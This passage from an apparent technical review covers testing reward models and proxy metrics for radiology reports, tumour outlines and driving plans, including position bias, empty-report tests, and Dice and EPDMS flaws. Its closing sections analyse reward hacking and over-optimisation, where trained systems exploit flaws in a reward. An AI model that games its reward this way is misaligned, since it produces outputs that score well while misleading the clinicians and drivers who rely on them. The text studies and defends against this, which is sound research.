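When Song and colleagues swapped the order of each pair, their critic changed its verdict on 18.2% of pairs, or about 212. Its accuracy hardly moved, from 76.0% to 76.5%, because about as many verdicts changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The critic was right in only one of the two orders on each of these pairs, so its accuracy on them averaged 50%, no better than chance. It was therefore right in both orders on about 67% of all pairs, which is a fairer measure of what it can reliably judge.

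A simpler classifier in the same study changed its prediction on 44% of pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. Measuring accuracy in only one order is therefore a poor way to detect this fault.

Developers can reduce position bias by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie. They can also train the judge to be consistent. *MJ1* (2026) describes a judge of generated images whose training reward depends partly on giving the same verdict after the images are swapped. Consistency alone is not enough, since a judge that always picks the brighter image is also consistent.

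### Swapping or removing the image

A reward model that takes an image as input may make little use of it. Li and colleagues trained reward models with images and found that average accuracy fell only 2.8 points, from 91.4%, when they removed the images at test time. When they left the images out of training as well, the drop was 1.2 points.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) offers a way to express such results that allows for guessing. If *a* is accuracy and *c* is the accuracy expected by chance, the share of performance that survives without the image is

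$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

On two visual benchmarks, a model without the images kept 83% and 85% of its raw accuracy, which makes the benchmarks look alike. After correcting for chance, the figures were 27% and 66%. For the reward models that Li and colleagues trained with images, chance is 50% and the corrected figure is about 93%, so almost everything those models had learned about their own datasets was in the text.

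Removing the image may make a model behave oddly if it wasn't trained on input without one. Giving it another patient's image avoids this. Schwartz and colleagues scored each ReXVal report against a randomly chosen other patient's X-ray and repeated the shuffle 20 times. With the right X-rays, RadRef's agreement with radiologists was 4.1 standard deviations above the average for the shuffled ones. Across six versions of the metric, the margin ranged from 2.0 to 4.1. The X-ray clearly affects the main version's scores, but the evidence is weaker for some of the others. Driving researchers could run the same test by keeping the two paths and substituting footage from another junction.

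A scorer can pass this test and still read images badly. Replacing the model that reads the X-rays in RadRef with a much smaller one reduced agreement with radiologists from 73.1% to 43.3%, which is below chance. The smaller model often gave a high probability to findings that the reference report ruled out.

They also swapped the stated reason for the scan, which RadRef uses to determine which findings matter most. With the right reason, RadRef ranked the radiologist's report above MAIRA-2's more often, but the difference was only 2.7 points, with a margin of error from −0.7 to 6.0, which includes zero. The rankings changed, so the reason does affect the score, but it is still unclear whether it improves the score.

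GREEN, CRIMSON and RadMatch don't receive the image, so this test does not apply to them. The equivalent test for a metric that compares texts is to swap the reports between patients. Agreement was 4.8 standard deviations above the shuffled average for GREEN and slightly below it for the word-matching metric BLEU-4.

### Scoring an empty output

Schwartz and colleagues also compared the scores of a report containing no findings and MAIRA-2's report on each of 150 X-ray studies. The table shows the results alongside each metric's agreement with radiologists on ReXVal. A tie between the two reports counts as half a win.

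| Metric | Agreement with radiologists, same X-ray | Empty report beats MAIRA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 57.5% | 90.7% |
| CRIMSON | 76.9% | 54.7% |
| RadRef | 73.1% | 30.7% |
| GREEN | 73.9% | 10.7% |
| BLEU-4 | 45.1% | 1.0% |

CRIMSON and GREEN agree with radiologists about equally often, but an empty report wins five times as often under CRIMSON as under GREEN. ReXVal contains no empty reports, so testing on it could not have revealed this difference. The difference matters to a developer choosing one of them as a reward, because tuning may lead a system to try reports with very little content.

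A low figure does not always reflect well on a metric. BLEU-4 is otherwise the worst metric in the table, but an empty report can hardly ever win under it because it shares no words with the reference. A high figure can also be justified. In *CRIMSON*, a report that calls an abnormal chest normal scores 0, and a draft scores below 0 when its false findings outweigh its correct ones. Silence therefore scores higher than a misleading report, and many radiologists would agree with that ranking.

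How often silence really is better depends on the model writing the reports. On X-rays from the same hospital, Corbière and colleagues counted an average of 2.28 significant errors in MAIRA-2's reports and 2.53 in a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. The difference is small enough that CRIMSON's 54.7% could be about right, but BERTScore's 90.7% is much harder to defend.

The test can also locate a fault. In a larger set of 500 studies, RadRef scored 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports below an empty report. Changing the model that reads the X-ray changed that share by 15.4 percentage points, while changing the model that parses the report changed it by less than 2. The fault is probably mostly in how RadRef reads images.

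### Changing one thing at a time

Edits take more work because someone has to write them and experts have to confirm that they change only what they should. The score should change when an edit changes the medical content, such as replacing "left" with "right", but not when the edit leaves the content the same.

Corbière and colleagues padded the 200 ReXVal reports in three ways. Repeating the whole report raised its average GREEN score by 0.08, although repetition tells the doctor nothing new. Developers who used GREEN as a training reward got longer, repetitive reports. Repeating the reports left RadMatch's error count unchanged for 94.5% of them. Adding five generic normal statements barely changed RadMatch's count, and adding three vague abnormal ones raised it by 2.3 errors per report, as it should.

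The largest experiment of this kind changed the reference reports instead. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 ways radiologists' reports differ without changing the meaning for the patient. They include using headings or free text, listing or summarising normal findings, and choosing between synonyms. A language model rewrote the references in each style, and 13 radiologists checked 480 of the rewrites against the originals. They found a difference that could affect treatment in only 1.2% of those rewrites.

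The rewrites changed scores a great deal. In one case, an AI-written report missed an old scar in the lung but correctly described the pleura, the lining around the lungs, as normal. The report scored 0.833 on GREEN against the original reference, but 0 against a rewrite that summarised the normal findings in broader terms.

Rewriting the references also changed which models looked best. On the Boston X-rays, the model Libra scored significantly higher than CheXOne on RadCliQ-v1, a metric that combines several others. With the rewritten references, Libra kept a significant lead under only two of the 12 styles, tied under four and was significantly worse under six. Part of the reason is vocabulary. In another dataset, the model MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports and MedGemma in 0.7%. When the references merged "heart" and "mediastinum" into that term, MedVersa's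 score rose and MedGemma's fell, although neither model's reports had changed.

CRIMSON was the most stable of the metrics Jeong and colleagues tested, partly because it ignores normal findings. A developer who uses one of the less stable metrics as a reward, with references from a single hospital, will partly reward the system for imitating that hospital's prose. Scoring each draft against several equivalent references would show how much of the reward comes from this imitation.

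RadJudge, the set of 30 cases that CRIMSON ranked perfectly, tests metrics on targeted differences between reports. It has three cases for each of ten skills. GREEN passed ten cases in total, with all three on location errors but none on normal findings, patient context or the relative importance of errors. Results for each skill are more informative than a single correlation because a developer can see which distinctions a metric misses.

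CRIMSON's developers built the test suite, and several of its categories follow CRIMSON's design. Only CRIMSON passed any of the patient-context cases, which depend on details such as the patient's age, and the older metrics do not take age into account. Agreement among three radiologists makes the expected answers credible, but it does not make the choice of questions neutral. GREEN's developers might have tested other things. A perfect score on this suite therefore mainly confirms that CRIMSON does what its developers intended.

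### Leaving out an annotator or a site

The most expensive test requires retraining the reward model once for each annotator. Each time, developers leave out that annotator's labels and then test the model on them. They can also leave out one hospital or city at a time.

Suppose the model agrees with the annotators it was trained on in 78% of new pairs, but with Dr Adams, whose labels it never saw, in only 66%. If her colleagues agree with her in 77%, the model has probably learned habits that she does not share. If they also agree with her in only 66%, she judges differently from everyone else, and the lower agreement may not be a fault in the model. This test needs some cases that several people have labelled, so it cannot be run on DriveCritic's test set, which has one annotator.

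Comparing a finished scorer with each expert separately takes less work and can hint at annotator artefacts. In the study by Schwartz and colleagues, CRIMSON agreed almost equally well with both readers about which AI-written reports had more false findings (75.8% and 76.0%). ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the radiologist's report, had 44.6% agreement with the first reader and 65.7% with the second. Both readers saw the radiologist's report beside the AI's, without labels. One possible explanation, which two readers are too few to test, is that the second reader relied more on the radiologist's report when deciding which claims were false. ROUGE-L's higher agreement with that reader would then reflect a reading habit rather than what the X-ray showed.

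Accuracy can fall sharply when the data source changes. The image reward models that Li and colleagues trained averaged 91.4% accuracy on new examples from their own dataset and 68.1% on the other two. The one trained on POVID, which contains inserted errors, fell from 100% to as low as 47.8%. The researchers then used a text-only scorer to split each unfamiliar test set into pairs it got right and pairs it got wrong. The full models, which could see the images, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only scorer got wrong, so they mostly failed where the text was misleading.

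The same split suggests a remedy. The researchers trained a text-only scorer alongside the main one and gave extra weight to the examples the text-only scorer got wrong, since those require looking at the image. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the artefacts first, which is useful when they are hard to see. With medical data, it may also give extra weight to wrongly labelled pairs, because they too look like examples where the text misleads, so experts should check the most heavily weighted pairs.

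### When style is part of expertise

A preference for a certain style can reflect good judgement. A surgeon in an emergency needs to see a collapsed lung reported in the first line, not after six normal findings. If the X-ray is unclear, "possible pneumonia" is better than "pneumonia". Jeong and colleagues argue that when a hospital is considering a system for its own use, following local conventions may be part of a report's quality. The hospital's reference reports should then reflect those conventions.

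DriveCritic's annotator may have preferred human paths because trained drivers had driven them well, leaving room for a cyclist or slowing before a blind corner. A critic may have learned to recognise those qualities, or only to tell recorded paths from library paths. Finding out which requires testing it on pairs without a human path.

A style preference can reasonably count as expertise if the experts can explain how it helps the reader or the passenger, and if they still hold it when they don't know where the output came from. Testers can check this by writing the same findings in two styles and asking radiologists, and the doctors who receive the reports, which they prefer. If the choice depends on where the radiologist trained, it is a convention. A hospital may still want to enforce it, but should use a written rule or a separate score, so that moving the system to another hospital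 does not require a new reward model.

Even a legitimate preference for style must not outweigh a dangerous error. The direct test is to take two drafts, put a significant error into the one with the better style, and check that the reward model now prefers the other draft.

Experts disagree about what counts as style. *CRIMSON* treats all normal findings as a matter of style. Corbière and colleagues treat most missing normal statements the same way, but not one that answers the doctor's question. On a scan for a blood clot in the lungs, RadMatch counts a missing "no pulmonary embolism" as a critical error, while CRIMSON gives the report the same score with or without that statement.

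## Where proxy metrics part from expert judgement

A proxy metric is an automatic score that stands in for expert judgement, such as an outline's overlap with a reference. Some developers tune a system directly on a proxy metric, and others use one to label the pairs that a reward model learns from. A team can work out many of a proxy metric's blind spots from its published formula before collecting any data, whereas annotator artefacts are hard to find because nobody planned them.

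### Overlap scores for outlines

The Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two outlines divided by their combined size, can favour the more dangerous of two errors.

Suppose a patient's tumour fills 1,000 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan), with 970 in the main mass and 30 in a separate lesion. One program outlines the main mass perfectly but misses the lesion. Another finds both but draws its outlines too tight, leaving out 150 voxels. The table also gives intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap between the program's outline and the true one by the total volume the two cover.

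| Outline | Correct voxels | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the 30-voxel lesion | 970 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| Finds everything, 150 voxels too tight | 850 | 0.919 | 0.850 |

The first outline scores higher, but its error is more dangerous, because a radiotherapy plan based on it would not target the missed lesion at all. The second error is spread thinly around the tumour's edge. If the tumour is roughly a sphere, losing 150 voxels moves that edge inwards by about a third of a voxel, and oncologists usually add a safety margin of several millimetres. Switching to IoU doesn't help, because IoU equals Dice/(2 − Dice) and so always ranks two outlines of the same tumour in the same order as Dice.

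Dice also depends heavily on the size of the object. An outline one voxel too tight all the way round scores 0.87 on a sphere with a radius of 12 voxels and 0.46 on one with a radius of 3. *Evaluation of the HD-GLIO Deep Learning Algorithm for Brain Tumour Segmentation* tested a program on 66 scans taken after surgery. For tumours that take up contrast dye, the median Dice was 0.86 for those larger than 1 cm³ but 0.40 across all sizes. The program's tumour volumes still agreed almost perfectly with the radiologists' (0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect), probably because a few large tumours dominate a comparison of volumes. Anyone who saw only the volumes would have thought the program worked well on every patient.

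Many researchers add HD95, the 95th percentile of distances between the predicted and reference boundaries. It is sensitive to stray edges that barely change Dice, but it excludes the farthest 5% of boundary points, which can include all of a small missed lesion.

### Boxes around objects

Object detectors usually get credit for a box if its IoU with the reference box passes a threshold, often 0.5. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) shows two boxes that both pass a threshold of 0.3, although one does not touch the object. This can happen with a thin, diagonal object, because most of its reference box is background.

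Boxes with the same IoU can also have very different faults. A box with the right centre and proportions but an IoU of 0.5 has sides either 71% of the correct length, which cuts off part of the object, or 141%, which includes all of it. Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022), in *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*, asked more than 70 people which they preferred. At IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, people significantly preferred the larger box for objects of every size. At 0.9, most had no preference or were split. When the researchers shifted the box instead, people preferred it to cover the front of objects that have a front and back.

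The participants were colleagues and peers of the researchers and judged everyday photographs, so the study provides little evidence about expert judgement. But the asymmetry matters for safety, because a box that is too small makes a cyclist seem to take up less of the road, while one that is too large mostly just delays the car.

### What experts think of the outlines

*Are we using appropriate segmentation metrics?* (Kofler, Ezhov and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed comparison of outline metrics with expert opinion. Fifteen radiologists, with ten years' experience on average, each rated 300 images of outlined brain tumours from one to six stars. The images covered 25 scans, each with four outlines and three viewing angles. Dice and the other metrics correlated only weakly to moderately with the ratings, and especially weakly for the part of the tumour that takes up contrast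 dye, which surgeons aim to remove completely. Results were similar when eight radiologists rated outlines on ultrasound images.

The radiologists also rated the human-made reference outlines lower (4.47 stars) than those from a leading program (4.71) or a combination of seven programs (4.79). To get a perfect Dice score, a program would therefore have to exactly match outlines that the radiologists considered worse.

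This does not prove that the metrics are useless, because most of the outlines were good and a narrow range of quality lowers any correlation. Kofler and colleagues expect that a wider range would have raised it, and they say they cannot separate faults in the metrics from faults in the references. The ratings were also based on images of a slice through the centre of the tumour, so a radiologist could not mark an outline down for missing a lesion elsewhere. When asked, the radiologists explained their choices by how well the outlines traced the edges. The study therefore can't show how they would have ranked the two outlines in the example above.

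Other blinded tests had similar results. In *Deep neural network to locate and segment brain tumors*, 20 neuroradiologists made 400 side-by-side comparisons of a program's outlines with those of the technicians who had produced its training data. They gave the program 7.31 out of 10 and the technicians 6.97. The program's mean Dice score against the technicians' outlines was 0.87 out of a possible 1, and some of the disagreement was probably the program improving on their work. *The illusory correlation between geometrical similarity and physician satisfaction in heart auto‐segmentation* compared a ready-made program with one trained at the hospital. Observers accepted the hospital-trained program's outlines significantly more often. But across the 17 items they assessed, a higher acceptance rate did not go with a higher Dice score or a consistent change in boundary distance.

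Many developers report a proxy metric without checking it against expert judgement. *From Vision to Context* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of programs that outline radiotherapy targets. All 13 reported Dice, but only six had an oncologist evaluate the outlines, and only two measured how long outlining took. *Deep Learning-Based CT Segmentation of a Non-radiopaque Hydrogel Rectal Spacer* even used metrics to define "clinically acceptable", as a Dice of at least 0.75 and a mean boundary distance of at most 2 mm. The researchers had a reason to skip visual scoring, since the spacer is invisible on CT, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that clinicians had accepted the outlines.

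In radiotherapy, an outline matters because of its effect on dose. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) warns that a slightly larger or smaller outline can change the calculated dose to an organ without a corresponding change in Dice. *Geometrically focused training and evaluation of organs‐at‐risk segmentation via deep learning* measured how closely Dice tracked the change in dose from using the program's outline, for the most heavily irradiated 2 cm³ of the bladder, rectum and bowel. Dice had a correlation of −0.15 with that change, explaining about 2% of the variation. A weighted version of Dice reached −0.54, or about 29%. The weighted version is better but still leaves most of the variation unexplained, so a team that cares about dose has reason to calculate it directly.

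### Word overlap, matched findings and CRIMSON

Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU can miss a dangerous difference. "Large left pneumothorax" and "large right pneumothorax" share two words out of three, but a doctor who acted on the wrong one might put a chest drain in the healthy side.

Other metrics compare findings instead of words. CheXbert checks a fixed list of findings, so it misses anything not on the list. RadGraph extracts findings and the relations between them. Both failed all three location cases in RadJudge, the test suite in *CRIMSON*, and neither accounts for how much a finding matters to the patient.

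CRIMSON is an attempt to write that priority into the metric. A language model, GPT-5.2, lists the abnormal findings in both reports and gives each a weight, following rules that the developers drew up with chest radiologists:

| Type of finding | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Tension pneumothorax | 1.0 |
| Needs action, but not urgent | Lung nodule | 0.5 |
| Needs no action, but worth recording | Well-placed tube | 0.25 |
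| Expected or harmless | Tortuous aorta | 0 |

The model then matches the findings in the two reports. A matched finding with weight *wᵢ* earns full credit if its details are right and less if they are wrong. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \dfrac{w_i}{w_i + e_i} \; - \; F}{W}$$

where *eᵢ* is 0.5 for each significant wrong detail, *F* is the total weight of the false findings, and *W* is the total weight of the findings in the reference. Missed findings earn nothing. If false findings outweigh the credit by an amount *A*, the score becomes −*A*/(1 + *A*), which keeps it above −1. When the reference is normal, a draft without false findings scores 1.

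Suppose the reference describes a tension pneumothorax, a lung nodule and a tortuous aorta, so that *W* is 1.5.

| Draft | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out only the aorta | 1.5 / 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side | (0.67 + 0.5) / 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Misses the nodule | 1.0 / 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Misses the pneumothorax | 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Calls the chest normal | 0 / 1.5 | 0.00 |
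| Misses both and invents a consolidation (weight 0.5) | −0.5 / (1 + 0.5) | −0.33 |

Most of this order is sensible, and a word-overlap metric probably wouldn't reproduce it. But the draft with the pneumothorax on the wrong side scores higher than the one that misses the nodule. CRIMSON's developers defend partial credit because a report that names the right problem directs the radiologist's attention to it. That argument holds only if a radiologist checks every draft against the image.

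Many small successes can also offset a dangerous omission in the score. If the patient had three more findings like the nodule, and the draft described them all correctly, it would score 0.67 instead of 0.33 despite missing the pneumothorax. A developer who wants to rule out such drafts needs a separate check for missed urgent findings.

The weights also depend on a language model's judgement. GPT-5.2 and a radiologist gave the same severity to 75% to 82% of the errors both had identified, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, but moving from "urgent" to the next level halves the weight.

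### Distance and rules in driving

The simplest driving metric is the average distance between a planned path and the one the human driver took. As with the tumour, this metric can give the more dangerous of two errors the better score. Suppose the driver passed a cyclist with one metre of clearance. A path that runs 0.9 metres closer to the cyclist has an average error of 0.9 metres and nearly causes a collision. A path on which the car slows down, and is 6 metres behind the human's position after four seconds, has an average error of about 3.4 metres.

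Rule-based metrics check for collisions directly. The best known is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS. It multiplies four scores, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, so a complete failure on any of them gives zero. It then multiplies the result by a weighted average:

$$\frac{5\,\text{progress} + 5\,\text{time to collision} + 2\,\text{lane keeping} + 2\,\text{comfort}_1 + 2\,\text{comfort}_2}{16}$$

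Lane keeping is 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, and 1 otherwise. Progress is the distance covered as a share of what a reference planner would cover. Suppose a car leaves its lane to pass a parked van and gets 0 for lane keeping and 0.95 for progress. If its other scores are perfect, its overall score is 0.86. A car that stays in its lane and gets 0.65 for progress, with the same perfect scores elsewhere, has an overall score of 0.89. Under these weights, leaving the lane raises the overall score only if it raises the progress score by more than 0.4, whatever the reason for leaving.

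Trained human drivers lose marks for reasonable driving on the NAVSIM driving benchmark. Song and colleagues report that these drivers average 0.92 on one part of the benchmark and 0.90 on another. Their collision scores are essentially perfect, and most of the marks they lose are for progress, lane keeping and one of the comfort measures. A planner that scored 0.95 might drive better than they do, or it might just keep to its lane where they would sensibly leave it.

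EPDMS matched the human annotator's preference in only 41.4% of DriveCritic's 1,166 test pairs. Song and colleagues chose pairs in which they expected the metric to fail, so this figure does not estimate its general accuracy. For example, in the 503 pairs that differ only in progress, the faster path always has the higher EPDMS, but the annotator preferred it in 199.

On the 862 clearer pairs that Sun and colleagues kept, EPDMS agreed with the annotator 56.5% of the time. Their other results suggest that this figure reflects which pairs were removed, rather than EPDMS doing better when the answer is clear. Distance from the human path agreed with the annotator on 70.5% of the same pairs, or 608 of 862. The human path is at zero distance from itself, so it always scores best on this metric, and those 608 are the pairs in which the annotator preferred it. The full set had 912 such pairs, so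 unless some labels changed, the annotator had preferred the human path in all 304 removed pairs.

In the full set, the annotator preferred the slower human path in exactly 304 of the progress-only pairs. If those are the pairs that Sun and colleagues removed, EPDMS was wrong on all of them, and removing them would alone raise its agreement to about 56%. The smaller test would then contain no progress-only pair in which the annotator preferred the more cautious path.

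### Scores from recordings and scores from driving

EPDMS is an open-loop metric, so it scores a planned path against a recording in which other road users do not react. In a closed-loop test, the system drives in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compiles published results for driving systems tested both ways.

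Across eight systems, PDMS, the predecessor of EPDMS, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. The correlation for distance from the human path, measured across seven systems, was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected because a smaller distance should go with better driving, but this one was not statistically significant. Rule-based scores therefore look much more useful than distance.

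But the 0.90 correlation comes from only eight systems, so by the usual approximation the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. Wang and colleagues also found that progress (0.83) predicted the driving score better than collision avoidance did (0.45), but eight systems are too few to establish that difference. The systems also vary in their sensors and underlying models, and repeated closed-loop runs of one system can differ by about 5 points.

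SafeDrive is the clearest exception to the overall pattern. It had the best scores of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and came third on PDMS, but only fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute its simulator ranking to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also write that the test protocol behind these scores records slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

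The closed-loop score is itself a proxy based on simulated traffic. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using at least one metric based on real recordings and one reactive simulation, because neither can replace the other. It also notes that simulation cannot establish what people would prefer in an ambiguous scene.

### Why correlation is not enough

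Clinical researchers have long faced this problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements they use in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the patients who took them died, compared with 26 in the placebo group.

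Irregular heartbeats did correlate with death, but that correlation came from comparing patients before anyone intervened, so it did not show what would happen when a drug changed the heartbeat. A proxy metric's correlation with expert ratings has the same limitation, because testers measure it on existing outputs, which tuning then changes.

In the tumour example, Dice may track expert opinion well among existing programs because poor programs both draw bad edges and miss lesions. But suppose a program misses the 30-voxel lesion and draws the main mass 150 voxels too small. Its Dice is 0.901. Correcting the edge would add 0.084, and finding the lesion would add 0.018. Tuning on Dice would therefore reward the edge correction almost five times as much, although a doctor would want the lesion found first.

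Medical researchers trust a surrogate outcome more when several trials show that treatments which improve it also improve the real outcome. Researchers can test a proxy metric in a similar way by tuning several models and checking whether those with larger gains on the metric also have larger gains in blinded expert ratings.

Kofler and colleagues came close to running such a test. They combined standard training objectives into new ones designed to predict the radiologists' ratings better, and trained four programs on them. Three senior radiologists then rated the resulting outlines for 50 patients. The radiologists could hardly tell these outlines from those of a program trained in the usual way, and did not rate them noticeably higher. One reason may be that the new objectives were mathematically similar to the old one.

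### What proxy metrics are good for

Proxy metrics are still worth keeping. They cost almost nothing to run, so a team can apply them to every version of a system and every case in an archive. Dice and rule-based scores also give the same result every time for the same inputs, whereas a radiologist may change her mind between readings. Metrics that rely on a language model are less consistent. CRIMSON's developers averaged five runs in one test because the model's answers varied.

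Fixed rules are also better at geometry than the vision-language models that might replace them. DriveJudge, which Sun and colleagues built, divides the work between the two. A vision-language model looks at the scene and decides which of seven rules apply, and ordinary code then measures how well the car followed them. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

where *s_m* is the result for rule *m*, *w_m* is its weight, and *g_m* is 1 if the model considers the rule relevant and 0 if not. When a car crosses the centre line to get round roadworks, for instance, the model can switch off lane keeping. To train it, the researchers assumed that a rule was irrelevant whenever people had judged the driving reasonable but the rule gave it a low score.

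DriveJudge was tested on 1,083 clips of human driving to measure how often a reasonable clip scored higher than an unreasonable one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The table gives the results for the smaller of its two models.

| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model scores the clip itself | 50.1% | 68.7% |
| Vision-language model chooses the rules, code applies them | 56.1% | 78.0% |
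| Simple image classifier chooses the rules, code applies them | | 55.1% |

Measuring with code added more than nine percentage points after training, but only when the model choosing the rules interpreted the scene correctly. EPDMS, which always applies every rule, scored 57.7%. The researchers, like DriveCritic's, had looked for clips where human driving broke the rules, so EPDMS would probably do better on ordinary traffic.

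DriveJudge also agreed with the annotator on up to 82.8% of the 862 DriveCritic pairs, compared with 76.3% for Song and colleagues' critic. That lead is harder to interpret because, if the removed pairs were those where the annotator preferred caution, the remaining progress-only pairs favour any metric that rewards progress.

More seriously, the published formula averages all the rules, including those on collisions, whereas EPDMS gives zero to a path that causes a crash. With equal weights, a path that failed both collision rules and passed the other five would score 0.71. The model can also switch off a collision rule, although its instructions describe those rules as always critical when other road users are present. A safer version would let the model use context to assess lane keeping, progress and comfort, but would always apply the collision rules and reject any path that fails them.

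The same approach works in medicine. A team can use separate checks for specific faults, such as a missed lesion, a missed urgent finding or an excessive dose to an organ, and reject outputs that fail any of them. It should set the thresholds using expert judgements of its own cases. *Auto-segmentation of organs-of-interest clinical acceptability & reproducibility framework* describes a way to do this for head and neck scans. Four specialists rate organ outlines from 1 to 5 without knowing their source, and the researchers look for the metrics that best predict the ratings. The team still needs to recheck these thresholds after tuning.

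## What happens when a model is trained against the reward

Every test so far uses a fixed set of outputs, but tuning a model against the reward changes its outputs. High-scoring outputs become more common, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. A reward model can therefore pass all of these tests and still lead training towards bad outputs.

Best-of-*n* sampling, the simplest way to optimise against a reward model, shows how quickly this can happen. The system writes *n* drafts for an image, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of drafts have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all others. A flawed draft wins whenever at least one of the *n* drafts has the flaw, which happens with probability

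$$1 - 0.99^n$$

The best of 4 drafts is flawed 4% of the time, compared with 15% for the best of 16 and 63% for the best of 100.

A test on random pairs would probably miss the problem. Only about 2% of pairs contain one flawed draft and one sound one, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about 8.5 points with 100 test pairs.

*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect in driving. Some developers use the benchmark's own score to choose the best of several planned paths, then report the results for that path. Choosing the best of six raised the average score by 0.90 to 1.34 points out of 100. In one system, 42% of the gain came from 1.18% of scenes, where the best and worst paths stayed within a metre of each other but their scores differed by at least 50 points. Much of the gain therefore came from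 sharp thresholds in the score.

### Why a low average error is not enough

A stricter accuracy test cannot rule this failure out. Suppose true quality and the reward both run from 0 to 1, and a reward model passes the test if its average error on the test drafts is at most *ε*. If a dangerous draft makes up a share *q* of the test data, scoring it 1 instead of 0 adds only *q* to the average error. So whenever *q* is smaller than *ε*, a reward model can pass the test and still give the dangerous draft the top score. A model trained against that reward, if it is able to produce any draft, will then produce the dangerous one every time.

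The argument holds only if the bad draft is rare in the test data and training can make it common. If every possible draft made up at least a share *q* of the test data, choosing the top-scoring draft could lower quality by at most *ε*/*q*, where *ε* is the average error. But a report that answers just 50 yes-or-no questions has about 10¹⁵ possible versions. At least one of them must have a share below 10⁻¹⁵, so the guarantee would require an average error smaller than that.

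The drift penalty limits how far training can go, but the result depends heavily on its strength *β*. The best tuned model under the penalty multiplies each draft's starting probability by *e* to the power of reward/*β*, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the flawed 1% of drafts have a reward of 3 and the rest have a reward of 0, the tuned model writes flawed drafts 17% of the time with *β* at 1 and 80% of the time with *β* at 0.5.

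*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a guarantee that combines the reward model's accuracy with the distance the system has moved. Take the starting model's outputs, and scale both the reward and the true quality to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is *r*, and *m* is the average reward after tuning, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

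where *χ*² measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-*n* sampling, *χ*² is (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1). The table shows the guarantee for a correlation of 0.8, assuming that rewards follow a bell curve.

| Drafts to choose from | Average reward of the chosen draft | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 1.97 | −0.11 |
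| 100 | 2.51 | −1.93 |

The reward keeps rising, but with 25 drafts the guarantee is already negative. This means that quality could fall despite a correlation of 0.8, not that it will. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition of failure that fits this calculation, calling a correlated proxy "hackable" if the system that maximises it is truly worse than the starting model.

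### How true quality rises and then falls

Researchers first measured over-optimisation carefully in chatbots. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people to judge answers, because asking people at every stage would have cost too much. They had the large model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models. The large model's score, treated as the true score in this experiment, rose at first and then fell.

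For best-of-*n* sampling, the true score followed the formula

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where *d* is a measure of distance from the starting model, and *α* and *β* (not the drift penalty this time) depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.25, for example, the peak is at a distance of 2, or about 148 drafts.

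| Drafts | Distance | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 drafts already give 90% of the best possible result. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

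They suggest two main reasons for the shape. The first is that the reward is true quality plus noise, and optimisation selects for both, so part of any high score is luck. If the noise has half the variance of true quality, only two-thirds of the rise in reward is real. Simple noise like this slows progress but doesn't make quality fall. The fall probably comes from the second reason, which is that some outputs are unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep raising the score past the length people find tedious.

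More training data helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. RadPref, with 100 pairs of reports, is far below that. The threshold may be lower for newer models, which have learned more before preference training begins.

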